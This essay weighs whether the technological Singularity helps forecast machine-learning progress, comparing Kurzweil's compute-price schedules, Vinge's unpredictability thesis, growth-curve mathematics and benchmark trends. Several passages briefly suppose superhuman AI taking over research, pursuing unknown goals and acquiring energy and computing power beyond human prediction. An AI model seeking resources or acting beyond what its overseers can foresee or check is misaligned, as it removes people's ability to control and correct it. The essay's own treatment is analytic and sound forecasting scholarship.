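# Is the Singularity a useful frame for forecasting progress in machine learning?

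## What people mean by the Singularity

The Singularity, or technological singularity, is a supposed future period in which machine intelligence makes technical progress too fast or too strange for earlier trends to describe. The idea owes as much to mathematicians and novelists as to computer scientists, and it has never had one settled meaning. Which meaning is used affects whether the idea can help forecast machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which systems learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. A forecaster can extrapolate from a claim about the general pace of technology, but not from a claim that forecasting itself will fail.

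### Three senses of the word

In the best-known version, the Singularity is a coming period of technological change so fast and deep that it permanently changes human life. The American inventor Ray Kurzweil describes it in *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He attributes it to a feedback loop rather than a single invention. Each generation of technology supplies better tools for making the next, so computing power multiplies at regular intervals, and success attracts money that shortens those intervals. Kurzweil predicts dates by extending the resulting curves. He also insists that the growth rates stay finite, and that the apparent break in history exists only for people who have not merged with their machines.

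Vernor Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science fiction writer, was more concerned with the limits of knowledge. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he expected technology to produce minds greater than human ones, possibly through AI, computer networks, brain–computer links or biology. He called their arrival "a point where our models must be discarded" and said the closest comparison was the rise of humans among the animals. He thought fast progress without superhuman minds would bring only a glut of technical riches, not a Singularity. In *Singular Visionary* (1995), a *Wired* interview with Kevin Kelly, he explained that he used the word "Singularity" because things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

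In its third sense, the Singularity is a mechanism that the British statistician I. J. Good described in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". (He also guessed that the first such machine would contain vast artificial neural circuitry, which still looks plausible.) Later writers call the loop recursive self-improvement, a term that covers any use of AI to help build better AI, whether or not the process speeds up. Economists have since modeled the loop mathematically.

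Eliezer Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, called these three schools accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. He pointed out that their modest forms support one another but their strong forms conflict. The modest forms hold that advances in technology speed up further advances, that smarter minds would make the future stranger, and that they would be better at making smarter minds. As an example of the conflict, someone might extend the historical growth of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of machines smarter than people. That forecast contradicts Vinge's strong claim that nobody can predict what such machines will do. It also contradicts Good's strong claim, because the old growth rate no longer applies once machines do the research.

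Evidence for one sense of the term may therefore not support another. Fifty years of smooth improvement in computer chips would support Kurzweil's picture but would not show whether AI systems can speed up AI research.

### Where the word came from

Stanislaw Ulam (1958), a mathematician, used the word in print in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir of his friend and colleague. He recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form. The recollection takes up one sentence of a long obituary and follows a remark by von Neumann that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science. It does not mention thinking machines, and Ulam gives no mechanism or date.

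Mathematicians were already using the term "singularity". The function 1/x, for example, has a singularity at zero, because its value grows past every finite limit as x shrinks towards zero. Astrophysicists borrowed the word for the centre of a black hole, where the equations give an infinite density. Physicists tend to take such an infinity as a sign that the theory no longer applies there. The word was therefore associated with both unbounded growth and the failure of a model before people applied it to technology, and later disagreements over its meaning divide roughly between the two.

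Good wrote of an "explosion", and Vinge later applied von Neumann's word, "singularity", to Good's machine. He did so first in a short opinion piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, which he lists in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as his first attempt at the subject in print, and then in his 1986 novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Vinge quoted both predecessors in his 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He thought von Neumann was still talking about ordinary progress, and that Good had seen the runaway but had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Kurzweil's 2005 book returned the emphasis to the acceleration of technology as a whole, which is closer to the conversation Ulam remembered than to anything Vinge wrote.

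### The shapes of growth

A good deal of the argument comes down to the shape of a curve, and one equation covers the main possibilities. Let A stand for some measure of how capable AI systems are. Then

dA/dt = kA^r

The left-hand side is how fast A is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the exponent r sets how strongly further progress depends on present capability. Toby Ord (2026), a philosopher at Oxford, treats this equation as the standard starting point in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, and economists use similar equations to model the growth of knowledge.

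When r is 0, capability makes no difference to the speed of progress, so A rises in a straight line. When r is ½, A rises with the square of time, which is faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. When r is exactly 1, doubling A doubles its speed, so A grows exponentially and doubles at fixed intervals.

Above 1, doubling A more than doubles its speed, so each doubling takes less time than the one before by a fixed factor. An endless series of shrinking intervals can have a finite sum. For example, two years, one year, six months and so on add up to four years. A would therefore pass every finite level before some definite date, t*. This is called singular growth, and the vertical line that the curve approaches at t* is its vertical asymptote. The curves are hyperbolic, meaning that A rises in proportion to 1/(t* − t) or a power of it.

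The table shows three cases that all start at A = 1 with a growth rate of 10% a year (k = 0.1, with continuous compounding).

| Years elapsed | r = 0.5 (slower than exponential) | r = 1 (exponential) | r = 1.5 (singular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 1.78 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4.00 |
| 15 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16.0 |
| 18 | 3.61 | 6.05 | 100 |
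| 19 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 7.39 | no finite value |

After two years the highest and lowest figures differ by about 2%, a difference that ordinary measurement error would hide. After five years, a quarter of the way to the asymptote, the singular curve is only 8% above the exponential one. Most of the divergence comes at the end, and between years 18 and 19 the singular curve quadruples while the exponential rises by about a tenth.

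A forecaster could do better by watching growth rates instead of levels. By year 5, the singular case is growing at about 13% a year and the slowest case at 8%, a much clearer difference than in their levels. But a growth rate is calculated from the difference between two imperfect measurements, so measurement errors affect it more, and it may take years of good data to establish that the rate has changed.

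Even if we were certain that a growth rate was rising, that would not prove that an asymptote lies ahead. Economists call growth super-exponential when its percentage rate keeps rising. In the simple equation above, all super-exponential growth is singular, but Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Suppose A, a measure of AI, grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, A would follow e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is finite at every date.

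Kurzweil's curves are exponential or "double" exponential (the growth rate grows exponentially), and neither kind has a vertical asymptote. An exponential also has no special point at which it takes off. Tim Tyler complains in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that every stretch of such a curve looks like every other. Changing the scale of the axes moves the "knee" that Kurzweil draws in his charts.

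Believers in singular growth do not usually expect anything to become infinite either, and Ord doubts that anyone in the field does. They expect growth to hit some limit before t*, much as crowding halts the exponential growth of a population, but think a hyperbola might fit well over a long stretch of growth before then.

### What forecasters of machine learning measure

All this is abstract until A is something people can count. Two common measures track what goes into AI systems. Training computation is the number of arithmetic operations a developer's computers carry out to produce a model. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a model needs to reach a given level of performance, and it improves when researchers find better methods. The two multiply, so a developer with ten times the computation and methods twice as efficient can do what would once have taken twenty times the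 computation.

Other measures, such as benchmarks, track outputs. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Scores are easy to understand but poor at showing long trends, because no model can get more than 100%. The research group Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate, meaning that scores get close to the maximum, within one to three years. A chart of one benchmark will therefore flatten eventually, whether or not AI progress is slowing.

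Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* sets out the method, which relies on overlap between the models tested on different benchmarks. If some models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a harder one, their results show how much harder the second is, and a chain of such comparisons can link an old model to a new one even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, so only differences between scores are meaningful. A change in the slope of the trend is a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down. The index has the same weaknesses as the benchmarks it combines, including that some developers tune their models to well-known tests.

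The evaluation group METR devised a measure in a more familiar unit, human working time. Its staff find out how long skilled people take over a range of computer tasks, give AI systems the same tasks, and estimate the length of task that each system completes half the time. That length is the system's time horizon. A system with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the system itself may take more or less time. Ord notes that METR's tasks stop at about 16 hours of human work, and that METR does not consider the current version of its tests fit for estimating longer horizons.

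The shape of a progress curve depends on the measure used. When Epoch AI launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon, so steady progress would appear as a straight line on the index and an exponential in time horizon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a straight-line rise in capability over time, but that isn't evidence against exponential growth in another measure. Chess has the same ambiguity. Its rating system is logarithmic, so a program that gains the same number of points each year also multiplies its odds of beating a fixed opponent by the same factor each year.

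An asymptote survives this kind of rescaling, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But the asymptote may mean less than it appears to. A time horizon could in principle go to infinity, and as Ord observes, that would show only that a system had become perfectly reliable at the sort of task METR sets. On a chart of the percentage of tasks completed, the same event would appear as a line reaching 100%.

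### What a useful frame must do

Yudkowsky's essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute mentions an old attempt to define the Singularity as the time when technology will be developing at its fastest. That definition alone is not a forecast, because it implies nothing about when that time will come or what it will be like. A frame for forecasting is a general picture of what to watch and what to expect. The Singularity has to meet four conditions to serve as one.

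1. It must name a quantity. "Machine intelligence" will not do, for the reasons just given; the time horizon on a stated set of tasks will.
2. It must give that quantity a path, or attach a date to some level of it. A range is fine if it is narrow enough to exclude something.
3. Its proponents must say beforehand what would count against it. Singular growth needs particular care here, since a disappointing year can always be explained by moving the asymptote further off. Someone who backed the last column of the table would have to stand by a growth rate of 20% in year 10, and give the curve up if the rate were still 10%.
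4. It must beat simpler rules.

An obvious, simple way to forecast a quantity is to plot it on a logarithmic chart, where equal distances stand for equal multiples, and extend a straight line. This assumes only that the recent percentage growth rate will continue, and it requires no theory of intelligence. A more elaborate idea that cannot improve on this method adds nothing to the forecast. Ord applies much the same standard to singular models, counting them as successful if they predict better than equally simple alternatives, such as exponentials, over some substantial range.

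Choosing the wrong curve can cause large forecasting errors in either direction. A straight line through the values at years 0 and 5 in the table's singular column is about a fifth too low at year 10, which a forecaster might accept, but at year 18 it gives 8 when the true figure is 100. If growth is actually exponential, a forecaster who trusted the singular curve will have predicted 100 for year 18 instead of the correct 6.

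## The case that computing trends lead there on a schedule

Kurzweil expects AI to match human intelligence by 2029 and the Singularity to arrive in about 2045. He bases both dates largely on the falling price of computation. He extends the past trend on a logarithmic chart, and he also has a theory of why the line should continue and why it should bend upwards.

### The law of accelerating returns

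Kurzweil (2001) claims in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that every evolutionary process speeds itself up, including biological evolution, and that his feedback loop of better tools and growing investment is one example. His best data, however, are about computers.

The most famous trend in computing is Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel. Moore observed that the number of transistors on a chip doubles at regular intervals, which he put at one year in 1965 and two years in 1975. Kurzweil prefers to track how many calculations per second a fixed sum of money buys. This measure captures other kinds of engineering progress, such as processors that do many operations at once, and it also applies to machines without transistors.

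Ray Kurzweil plotted calculations per second per $1,000 for 49 calculators and computers, starting with the electromechanical machines of the 1890 US census. They spanned five technologies: electromechanical devices, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Simple exponential growth would have given a straight line on his logarithmic chart, but the points curved upwards. The doubling time fell from three years between 1910 and 1950 to two years between 1950 and 1966, and to about one year by 2001.

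Kurzweil accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, with a slow start, a steep rise and a levelling off as engineers exhaust its potential. He argues that another technology then takes over, so overall performance keeps climbing. He counts Moore's law as the latest of five such curves. In 2001 he expected it to end by 2019, when transistors would be a few atoms wide, and three-dimensional circuits to succeed it.

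### From a price curve to a date

The 2001 essay includes a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge then grows in proportion to itself, which gives an ordinary exponential. To get the upward bend, he adds N, total spending on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially too:

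dW/dt = cNW

Here c is a constant. The percentage growth rate of W is now cN, which rises exponentially, so W and V follow a double exponential. (The solution printed in the essay has t² in the exponent, which gives slower growth than the equations imply.) All the extra acceleration in this model comes from spending. If spending levelled off, computing power per dollar would go back to growing at a constant percentage rate.

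Kurzweil then fitted a double exponential to the twentieth-century data. For any year Y, his formula is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000, from the formula | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | 1.2 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 × 10⁹ | 14 months |
| 2023 | 1.1 × 10¹⁶ | 11 months |
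| 2045 | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 8 months |

To relate this curve to human intelligence, he estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. On his curve, $1,000 buys that much computing power in about 2023 and the equivalent of ten billion brains in about 2049. The curve is so steep that a tenfold error in the brain estimate would move the 2023 date by only about three years.

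The 2045 date comes from Kurzweil's 2005 book. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, the research group AI Impacts reconstructs the calculation roughly as follows.

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10¹⁷ calculations per second.
2. The world will by then spend about $1 trillion a year on computation, enough for a billion such purchases. Each year's new machines will perform between 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ calculations per second. The lower figure is about the capacity of all living human brains.
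3. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. A year's new machines will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.
4. The change in the early 2030s will not be profound enough to count as the Singularity, but the change in the mid-2040s will.

The last step is a judgement, and AI Impacts finds no clear reason for it. Machines that matched all of humanity might well cause upheaval in the early 2030s, so a billion times that capacity looks more like an upper bound than a threshold. Kurzweil has also changed his description of the event while keeping the date. In 2005 he described machine intelligence a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he describes people who merge with AI and gain "millions of times" the computational power of their biology, which is up to a thousand times less demanding.

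Neither book requires anything to become infinite. Ord recounts a 2003 exchange with Vinge and the roboticist Hans Moravec in which Kurzweil rejected equations with a vertical asymptote. He thought it more plausible that capability A follows

dA/dt = kA log(A)

Growth like this could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each researcher's productivity rose in proportion to the logarithm of A. The result is again a double exponential, in which A squares at regular intervals, going from 10 to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. Kurzweil objected to the asymptote on the grounds that a finite world could hardly yield infinite knowledge.

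### What the trends have done

By Kurzweil's own figures, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote his 2024 book as it did in 2005, after inflation. That is a doubling every 16 months over 18 years. Doubling every year would have multiplied computing power by 262,000, and his 2001 formula implies a factor of about 220,000. Growth remained exponential, but its average pace was slower than the one he reported in 2001, not faster, as it would have been if growth had accelerated.

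The 2045 date depends on that bend. Steps 2 and 3 require the annual output of computing power to rise between a millionfold and a billionfold in little more than a decade. If spending stayed at $1 trillion and computing power per dollar doubled every 16 months, the rise would take 27 to 40 years, and the date would slip to between about 2060 and the early 2070s. The 2024 book's millionfold threshold makes 2045 possible again, but only from the most optimistic starting point. Kurzweil nevertheless writes that "we have kept on schedule".

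Other measurements are less favourable to him. His chart follows the best machine available at each date, whereas Epoch AI looked at 470 graphics processors, the type of chip developers use to train most AI systems. It found in 2022 that their performance per dollar had doubled about every two and a half years since 2006.

Transistors have kept shrinking past the 2019 deadline, though more slowly than under Moore's two-year rule. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors, and Nvidia's H100, an AI chip released in 2022, has 80 billion, partly because it is a bigger chip. The number of transistors per square millimetre rose about 17-fold, doubling roughly every two and a half years.

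The computation used in the largest training runs has grown much faster than any of this. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that it had grown four- to fivefold every year since 2010. Cheaper chips explain only part of that growth. Epoch also estimated that the cost of the largest runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016. If both rates applied over the same years, each dollar bought about twice as much computation as the year before, and higher spending accounted for more than half of the growth.

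The trend in training computation is hard to extrapolate over decades because it depends on rising spending. If costs grow 2.4 times a year, they rise 80-fold in five years and more than 6,000-fold in ten. Kurzweil includes spending in his theory but assumes it grows exponentially of its own accord, whereas a forecaster has to ask who will pay. If budgets stopped growing, training computation would still rise, but at a rate closer to doubling each year than quadrupling.

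Algorithms have also quickly become more efficient, which Kurzweil's hardware calculation leaves out. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The uncertainty is wide, from 5 to 14 months. At the central estimate, better methods had the same effect as almost tripling computation every year. Combined with the growth in computation itself, they amounted to a more than tenfold increase a year. Progress in AI has therefore outpaced the price curve on which Kurzweil based his dates, because of factors the curve doesn't include.

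### Whether the curves must flatten

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, argues that nothing in nature grows exponentially for long. In a fenced field, rabbits multiply in proportion both to how many there are and to how much room remains. Their population follows an S-curve, which at first looks almost the same as an exponential. By the time the two curves differ by 15%, the population has reached 13% of its ceiling and can grow only a further sevenfold. In his example of American oil production, an exponential fits the cumulative total well from 1859 to 1951 but not afterward.

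Kurzweil replies that each technology follows an S-curve, but the next technology's curve starts before the last one flattens. Modis answers that a series of S-curves can itself add up to a larger S-curve. Italy's railways, for example, spread in three waves that together levelled off. Kurzweil does not claim that growth can go on for ever, but in 2001 he thought computing would not approach the physical limits of matter and energy for a couple of centuries. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), he maintains that he and Modis disagree only about how long the curves will take to level off.

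Forecasters cannot settle this large disagreement from the shape of the curve. Modis's sevenfold limit applies only if growth has already begun to fall behind the exponential. If it hasn't, the ceiling could be ten times the present level or ten billion times, and the data so far would look much the same. Modis met this problem when he fitted an S-curve to 2,000 years of world population and got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75%.

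The ceilings Modis predicted have proved too low. In 2005 he estimated that internet use in the United States had already levelled off at 72% of the population, but Fisher and Severini put it at around 92% twenty years later. In 2012 he expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise by less than a factor of eight before it stopped. The H100 has 26 times as many as the Poulson chip he cited as evidence of a slowdown, although it is a different kind of processor. Modis is surely right that the curves will flatten eventually, but he has no reliable way to predict when.

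### The dispute over milestones

Kurzweil also makes the broader claim that technological change of every kind is speeding up. He estimated in 2001 that the rate of "paradigm shifts", or fundamental changes of method, doubles every decade. On that basis he expected the twenty-first century to bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. One of his main pieces of evidence is a chart of milestones in the history of life and technology, which get closer together towards the present.

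In *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2000) questioned whether such trends predict anything or whether people were connecting arbitrarily chosen points. Some of the most damaging evidence comes from Modis, who collected much of the data. He grouped 302 events from 15 timelines into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, but admits that only 12 of the timelines were independent. He supplied the dates for one himself, another consisted of his own guesses, and some data came from a biology professor's class assignment.

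Another, simpler explanation for the crowding is that people know more about recent events and rate them as more important. When someone told Modis that he should have included Facebook because it mattered as much as the internet, Modis wondered whether anyone would remember either in a thousand years.

Modis used the data to forecast future milestones. He measured the change each milestone brings by how soon the next one follows, and fitted both an exponential and an S-curve. On the exponential, each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before, so this is singular growth, which Kurzweil himself thought implausible. The exponential put the next milestones in 2009, 2015 and 2018, with one every six days by 2022 and infinite change within another year. The S-curve put the next one in 2033. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis counts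 the absence of the milestones the exponential predicted as confirmation that there is no need for a Singularity.

The exponential fit has clearly failed, since nobody thinks change became infinite in 2023. It is less clear whether the individual milestones failed to appear. Modis saw none, but an AI researcher might count the rise of deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) in the early 2010s. A forecaster who can choose the milestones afterwards can make either curve look right or wrong.

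Kurzweil has a good answer as far as the 2045 date is concerned. In 2006 the writer Kevin Kelly discussed a version of the milestone chart extended to the present day. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, called the extension "utterly invalid". Both axes of the chart are logarithmic, and one of them shows time before the present. A straight line on it means that the gap between milestones is a fixed fraction of the time since they occurred. If the line continued, infinitely many milestones would fall just before today, whatever today's date was. Kurzweil said that the chart showed only that change had accelerated in the past, and that forecasters should extend charts with an ordinary time axis, such as price against year. The weakness of the milestone data therefore undermines his estimate of 20,000 years of progress but not his hardware schedule.

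### From calculations to ability

Kurzweil calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" for intelligence. He expects the software to come mainly from studying the brain. Researchers would scan it in ever finer detail, work out how each region processes information, and reproduce those methods on a computer.

His evidence that they could do this in time is mostly about tools. The 2005 book reports that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year. In his 2006 reply, he adds that the human genome compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes, so the brain's design must be far simpler than the brain itself. He also cites working simulations of individual brain regions, which suggest that a whole brain would need between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁶ calculations per second, no more than his earlier estimate.

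These arguments make it plausible that human-level software is possible, but they do not establish when it will arrive. AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil never measures software progress in years or compares it with hardware progress, so nothing ensures that the software will be ready when the hardware is. Scanner resolution could double every year without our understanding of thought improving as quickly. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed that this understanding grows exponentially.

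Lanier doubted that software was improving even on ordinary computers, which he said took longer to respond to a keypress than they had fifteen years earlier. Kurzweil replied on the website Edge that anyone who believed this should try to get some work done on a fifteen-year-old machine. He attributed the delays to users' demand for more sophisticated functions. That is a fair defence of word processors, but it gives little evidence of whether anyone was getting closer to software that could think.

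AI developers made most of their progress by training neural networks on enormous quantities of text and other data, without copying the brain in detail. The 2001 essay had mentioned something similar, computers that would learn by reading the world's literature, but Kurzweil thought brain scanning was more promising. Training has given hardware a more direct role than he described, because developers can get a better model by using more computation to train it. The gains are regular enough that researchers describe them with formulas called scaling laws.

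But this route also weakens the link between his hardware figures and his dates. He treats 10¹⁶ calculations per second as the capacity of a human brain, and so as a milestone for machines. If better methods halve the computation needed for a given task every eight months, the same hardware can support far more ability in 2029 than in 2023. If nobody had found the right methods, that hardware could have run for decades without reaching human-level ability. The price of computation can help a forecaster estimate when a training run of a certain size will become affordable, but predicting what the resulting system will be able to do requires a separate measurement of ability.

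## The case that it marks where forecasting stops

Vinge relied on the same hardware trend as Kurzweil, but he extended it only to the point where superhuman intelligence arrives. In his 1993 essay, he wrote that he would be surprised if that happened before 2005 or after 2030, a period that has not yet ended. He offered no trend for what would follow. If he was right, the Singularity is useful to forecasters mainly because it marks the point where they should stop forecasting.

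### Why cleverer minds would defeat a forecast

Vinge described four routes to superhuman intelligence: AI, computer networks, brain–computer links and biology. The first three depend largely on better hardware. He suspected that enhancing people would be easier than building a mind from scratch, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems. A forecaster who followed only AI programs could therefore miss the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

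Part of Vinge's argument is about speed. Animals adapt only as fast as natural selection allows, but people can try out actions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to run such simulations faster still would open a similar gap between themselves and us. Faster thinking alone would only speed up progress, which a forecaster could still project.

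Vinge called a human-like mind running at high speed "weakly superhuman", and he doubted that speed mattered more than the kind of mind. A dog that thought very fast for a thousand years might still have no human insight. "Strong" superhumanity would take a different design. He imagined minds that communicate far faster than speech allows, and that copy, merge and resize parts of themselves. Such minds would have no clear unit to count, and many ordinary forecasts depend on having one. For instance, an economist who expects research to grow with the number of researchers has to be able to count them.

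Vinge came to this view through his fiction. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the discussion forum LessWrong, reproduces his account. After his story "Bookworm, Run!", he tried to write something like a sequel about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, saying "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge decided that writers face this problem whenever they imagine intelligences greater than their own. He thought the same problem would arise in history, at "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied".

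Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of mathematics and AI, also gives a short proof that people cannot predict every choice of a system more capable than they are. Its example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Anyone who could predict Deep Blue's every move could play at least as well by making the same moves. Its programmers could not play that well, so they could not have predicted every move, at least without a computer's help. By the same reasoning, nobody who is worse at AI research than some future system can foresee each experiment it will run. The proof is sound, but it covers only exact choices, which forecasters of machine learning seldom try to predict.

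### What it asks of a forecaster

Vinge's view implies that forecasts need wider error bars after the threshold, though it gives no growth rate for that period. Suppose that some measure of AI has tripled every year, and a forecaster is fairly sure it will keep growing between 2.5- and 3.5-fold a year. Over two years, it would grow about 6- to 12-fold. If AI systems cleverer than any human researcher took over the research, the forecaster might have to allow for anything from no growth to thirtyfold growth each year. The two-year range would then run from no growth to 900-fold growth.

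The date of the threshold is also uncertain, so the wide range starts to matter well before the threshold becomes likely. A 90% interval leaves out only 10% of the probability, so it has to include some outcomes beyond the threshold once the chance of crossing it by the target date exceeds 10%. A forecaster can avoid giving one enormous range by making the forecast conditional. They might forecast a 6- to 12-fold rise if people are still doing most AI research in two years, give a separate probability for that condition, and perhaps make no forecast if it isn't met.

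Vinge's 1993 essay also suggests signs that a Singularity is approaching, including automation of ever higher-level jobs, lasting technological unemployment, and radical ideas that become commonplace ever faster. In 1998 Vinge added a sharper test based on how people build software. He imagined a law under which software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each tenfold improvement in hardware adds the same fixed amount. He would bet on that law and against a Singularity if programmers kept to deterministic engineering methods, but he thought a Singularity was likely if they turned to nondeterministic, biological methods for their most powerful systems. Machine learning looks much more like the second case. Vinge deserves credit for that, but it doesn't show whether people can predict what superhuman systems will do.

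### Predicting the winner but not the moves

A novice watching Deep Blue play another novice cannot guess its next move but can confidently predict who will win. *Vingean uncertainty* points out that the stronger we think a program is, the less sure we are of its moves and the more sure we are of the result. The article illustrates this with an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which picks each move at random using the probabilities an observer gives to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer's forecast of the next move is then the same for both players, but the forecast of the result is very different. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably better than the observer realised, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

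*Belief in Intelligence* gives the more everyday example of a passenger who may be unable to predict a single turn on a friend's drive to the airport but still know where the car will end up.

Forecasters of machine learning have long predicted many results of research without predicting the ideas behind them. Nobody in 2012 could have listed the better training methods that researchers would find over the next decade, but the combined effect of those methods was regular enough for Epoch AI to summarize it as a single rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency.

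The chess reply works best when we know the agent's goal. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would try to win, but people may not know the goals of a superhuman AI system. *Vingean uncertainty* offers a partial answer. If we found an alien machine with superconducting cables, we could infer that its makers wanted to move electricity efficiently, without knowing what the electricity was for. Agents with very different goals may still need some of the same resources, so a forecaster might reasonably expect them to seek more energy and computing power.

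A harder problem is that chess is a closed game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* observes that a novice cannot imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that the program will not knock the board over. Nobody has a complete list of the actions possible in the real world. A system might succeed in a way that makes the forecaster's chosen measure irrelevant, as a new kind of computer would make forecasts of chip prices irrelevant.

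The reply also gives no dates or amounts. "AI researchers will succeed in building better AI" is the same kind of forecast as "Deep Blue will win". It is probably true, but a forecaster wants to know how much better the next system will be and when it will arrive. The chess example refutes the claim that we can know nothing about cleverer agents, but uncertainty could still increase greatly.

### The limits on any mind

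The economist Robin Hanson, in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied. Two weeks of open discussion followed in September 1998 on an email list for Extropians, who hoped technology would free people from biological limits.

Vinge compared people trying to understand superhumans to goldfish trying to understand people. Hanson answered that goldfish fail because they cannot think abstractly, not because they rank lower than us on a single scale of intelligence. People have general language and several sciences of mind, and groups of people can manage systems that no member fully understands. He expected our view of the future to fade gradually, as it always has, instead of ending abruptly.

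The physicist Michael Nielsen objected that a prediction only has to make some outcomes more probable than others, and physics already excludes some. Signals almost certainly cannot travel faster than light, for example. In 1982 physicists used principles from the 1920s to show that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. People can therefore discover limits on future technology without knowing what that technology will be. The philosopher Max More emphasised economic limits. A superintelligence would still need money and people's cooperation, and it would have to wait for the results of its experiments.

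Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson, and now claimed only that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past. He also agreed that some clearly stated goals would remain out of reach for any intelligence. He had even come to find it plausible that the conscious part of a superhuman mind would be no deeper than a person's, although it would draw on extraordinarily good intuition. He was less willing to accept that superhumans would depend on ordinary humans, because he thought they might soon have their own infrastructure.

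Because of these concessions, Hanson (1998) mostly accepted in *Singularity* that Vinge did not literally mean "unknowable", and turned to how fast change would come. Hanson later wrote an economic forecast of the world after the Singularity. Vinge praised its "spectacular insights" but thought that "weirdness necessarily leaks into the latter part".

Hanson and Nielsen were surely right that some prediction is possible, but physical laws do little to narrow a forecast of machine learning. The speed of light doesn't help a forecaster decide whether next year's systems will be twice or a hundred times as capable. Economic limits are more useful over short periods. A chip factory takes years to build, so a forecaster can estimate next year's supply of chips fairly well, whether people or machines do the research. That estimate might lower the upper end of the 1-to-900 range a lot, but probably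 not to 12.

### Whether the horizon recedes

Some participants in the 1998 discussion suspected that nobody would ever reach the Singularity. As their tools and knowledge improved, people would see further ahead, and the point where prediction failed would recede. One commentator, Alexander Chislenko, preferred the term "Concept Horizon" because a horizon depends on where the observer stands.

Vinge accepted this for people who had themselves become superhuman. But he expected a change as large as the one from chimpanzee to human, and he doubted that the person would still be the same observer afterward. He compared it to an embryo becoming a child, which it would be odd to describe as a shift in the embryo's horizon.

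For a forecaster, it matters more whether forecasting tools keep up with AI progress. The Deep Blue proof applies to people without a computer's help, but a forecaster could ask one AI system what another was likely to do. If AI systems improved at forecasting as quickly as at research, the horizon might stay about the same distance ahead, but it would move closer if forecasting lagged behind. Either way, people would have to decide how much to trust answers they could not check themselves.

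### What pattern of errors would support the claim

One set of accurate, specific forecasts would be enough to refute the claim that the future beyond the threshold is completely unpredictable. Vague forecasts would not count, because anyone can be well calibrated by being vague enough. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, events given a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. If Deep Blue has 20 legal moves, an observer can guarantee this by giving each move a 5% chance. Vinge's claim therefore has to be that forecasts across the threshold cannot be both calibrated and informative.

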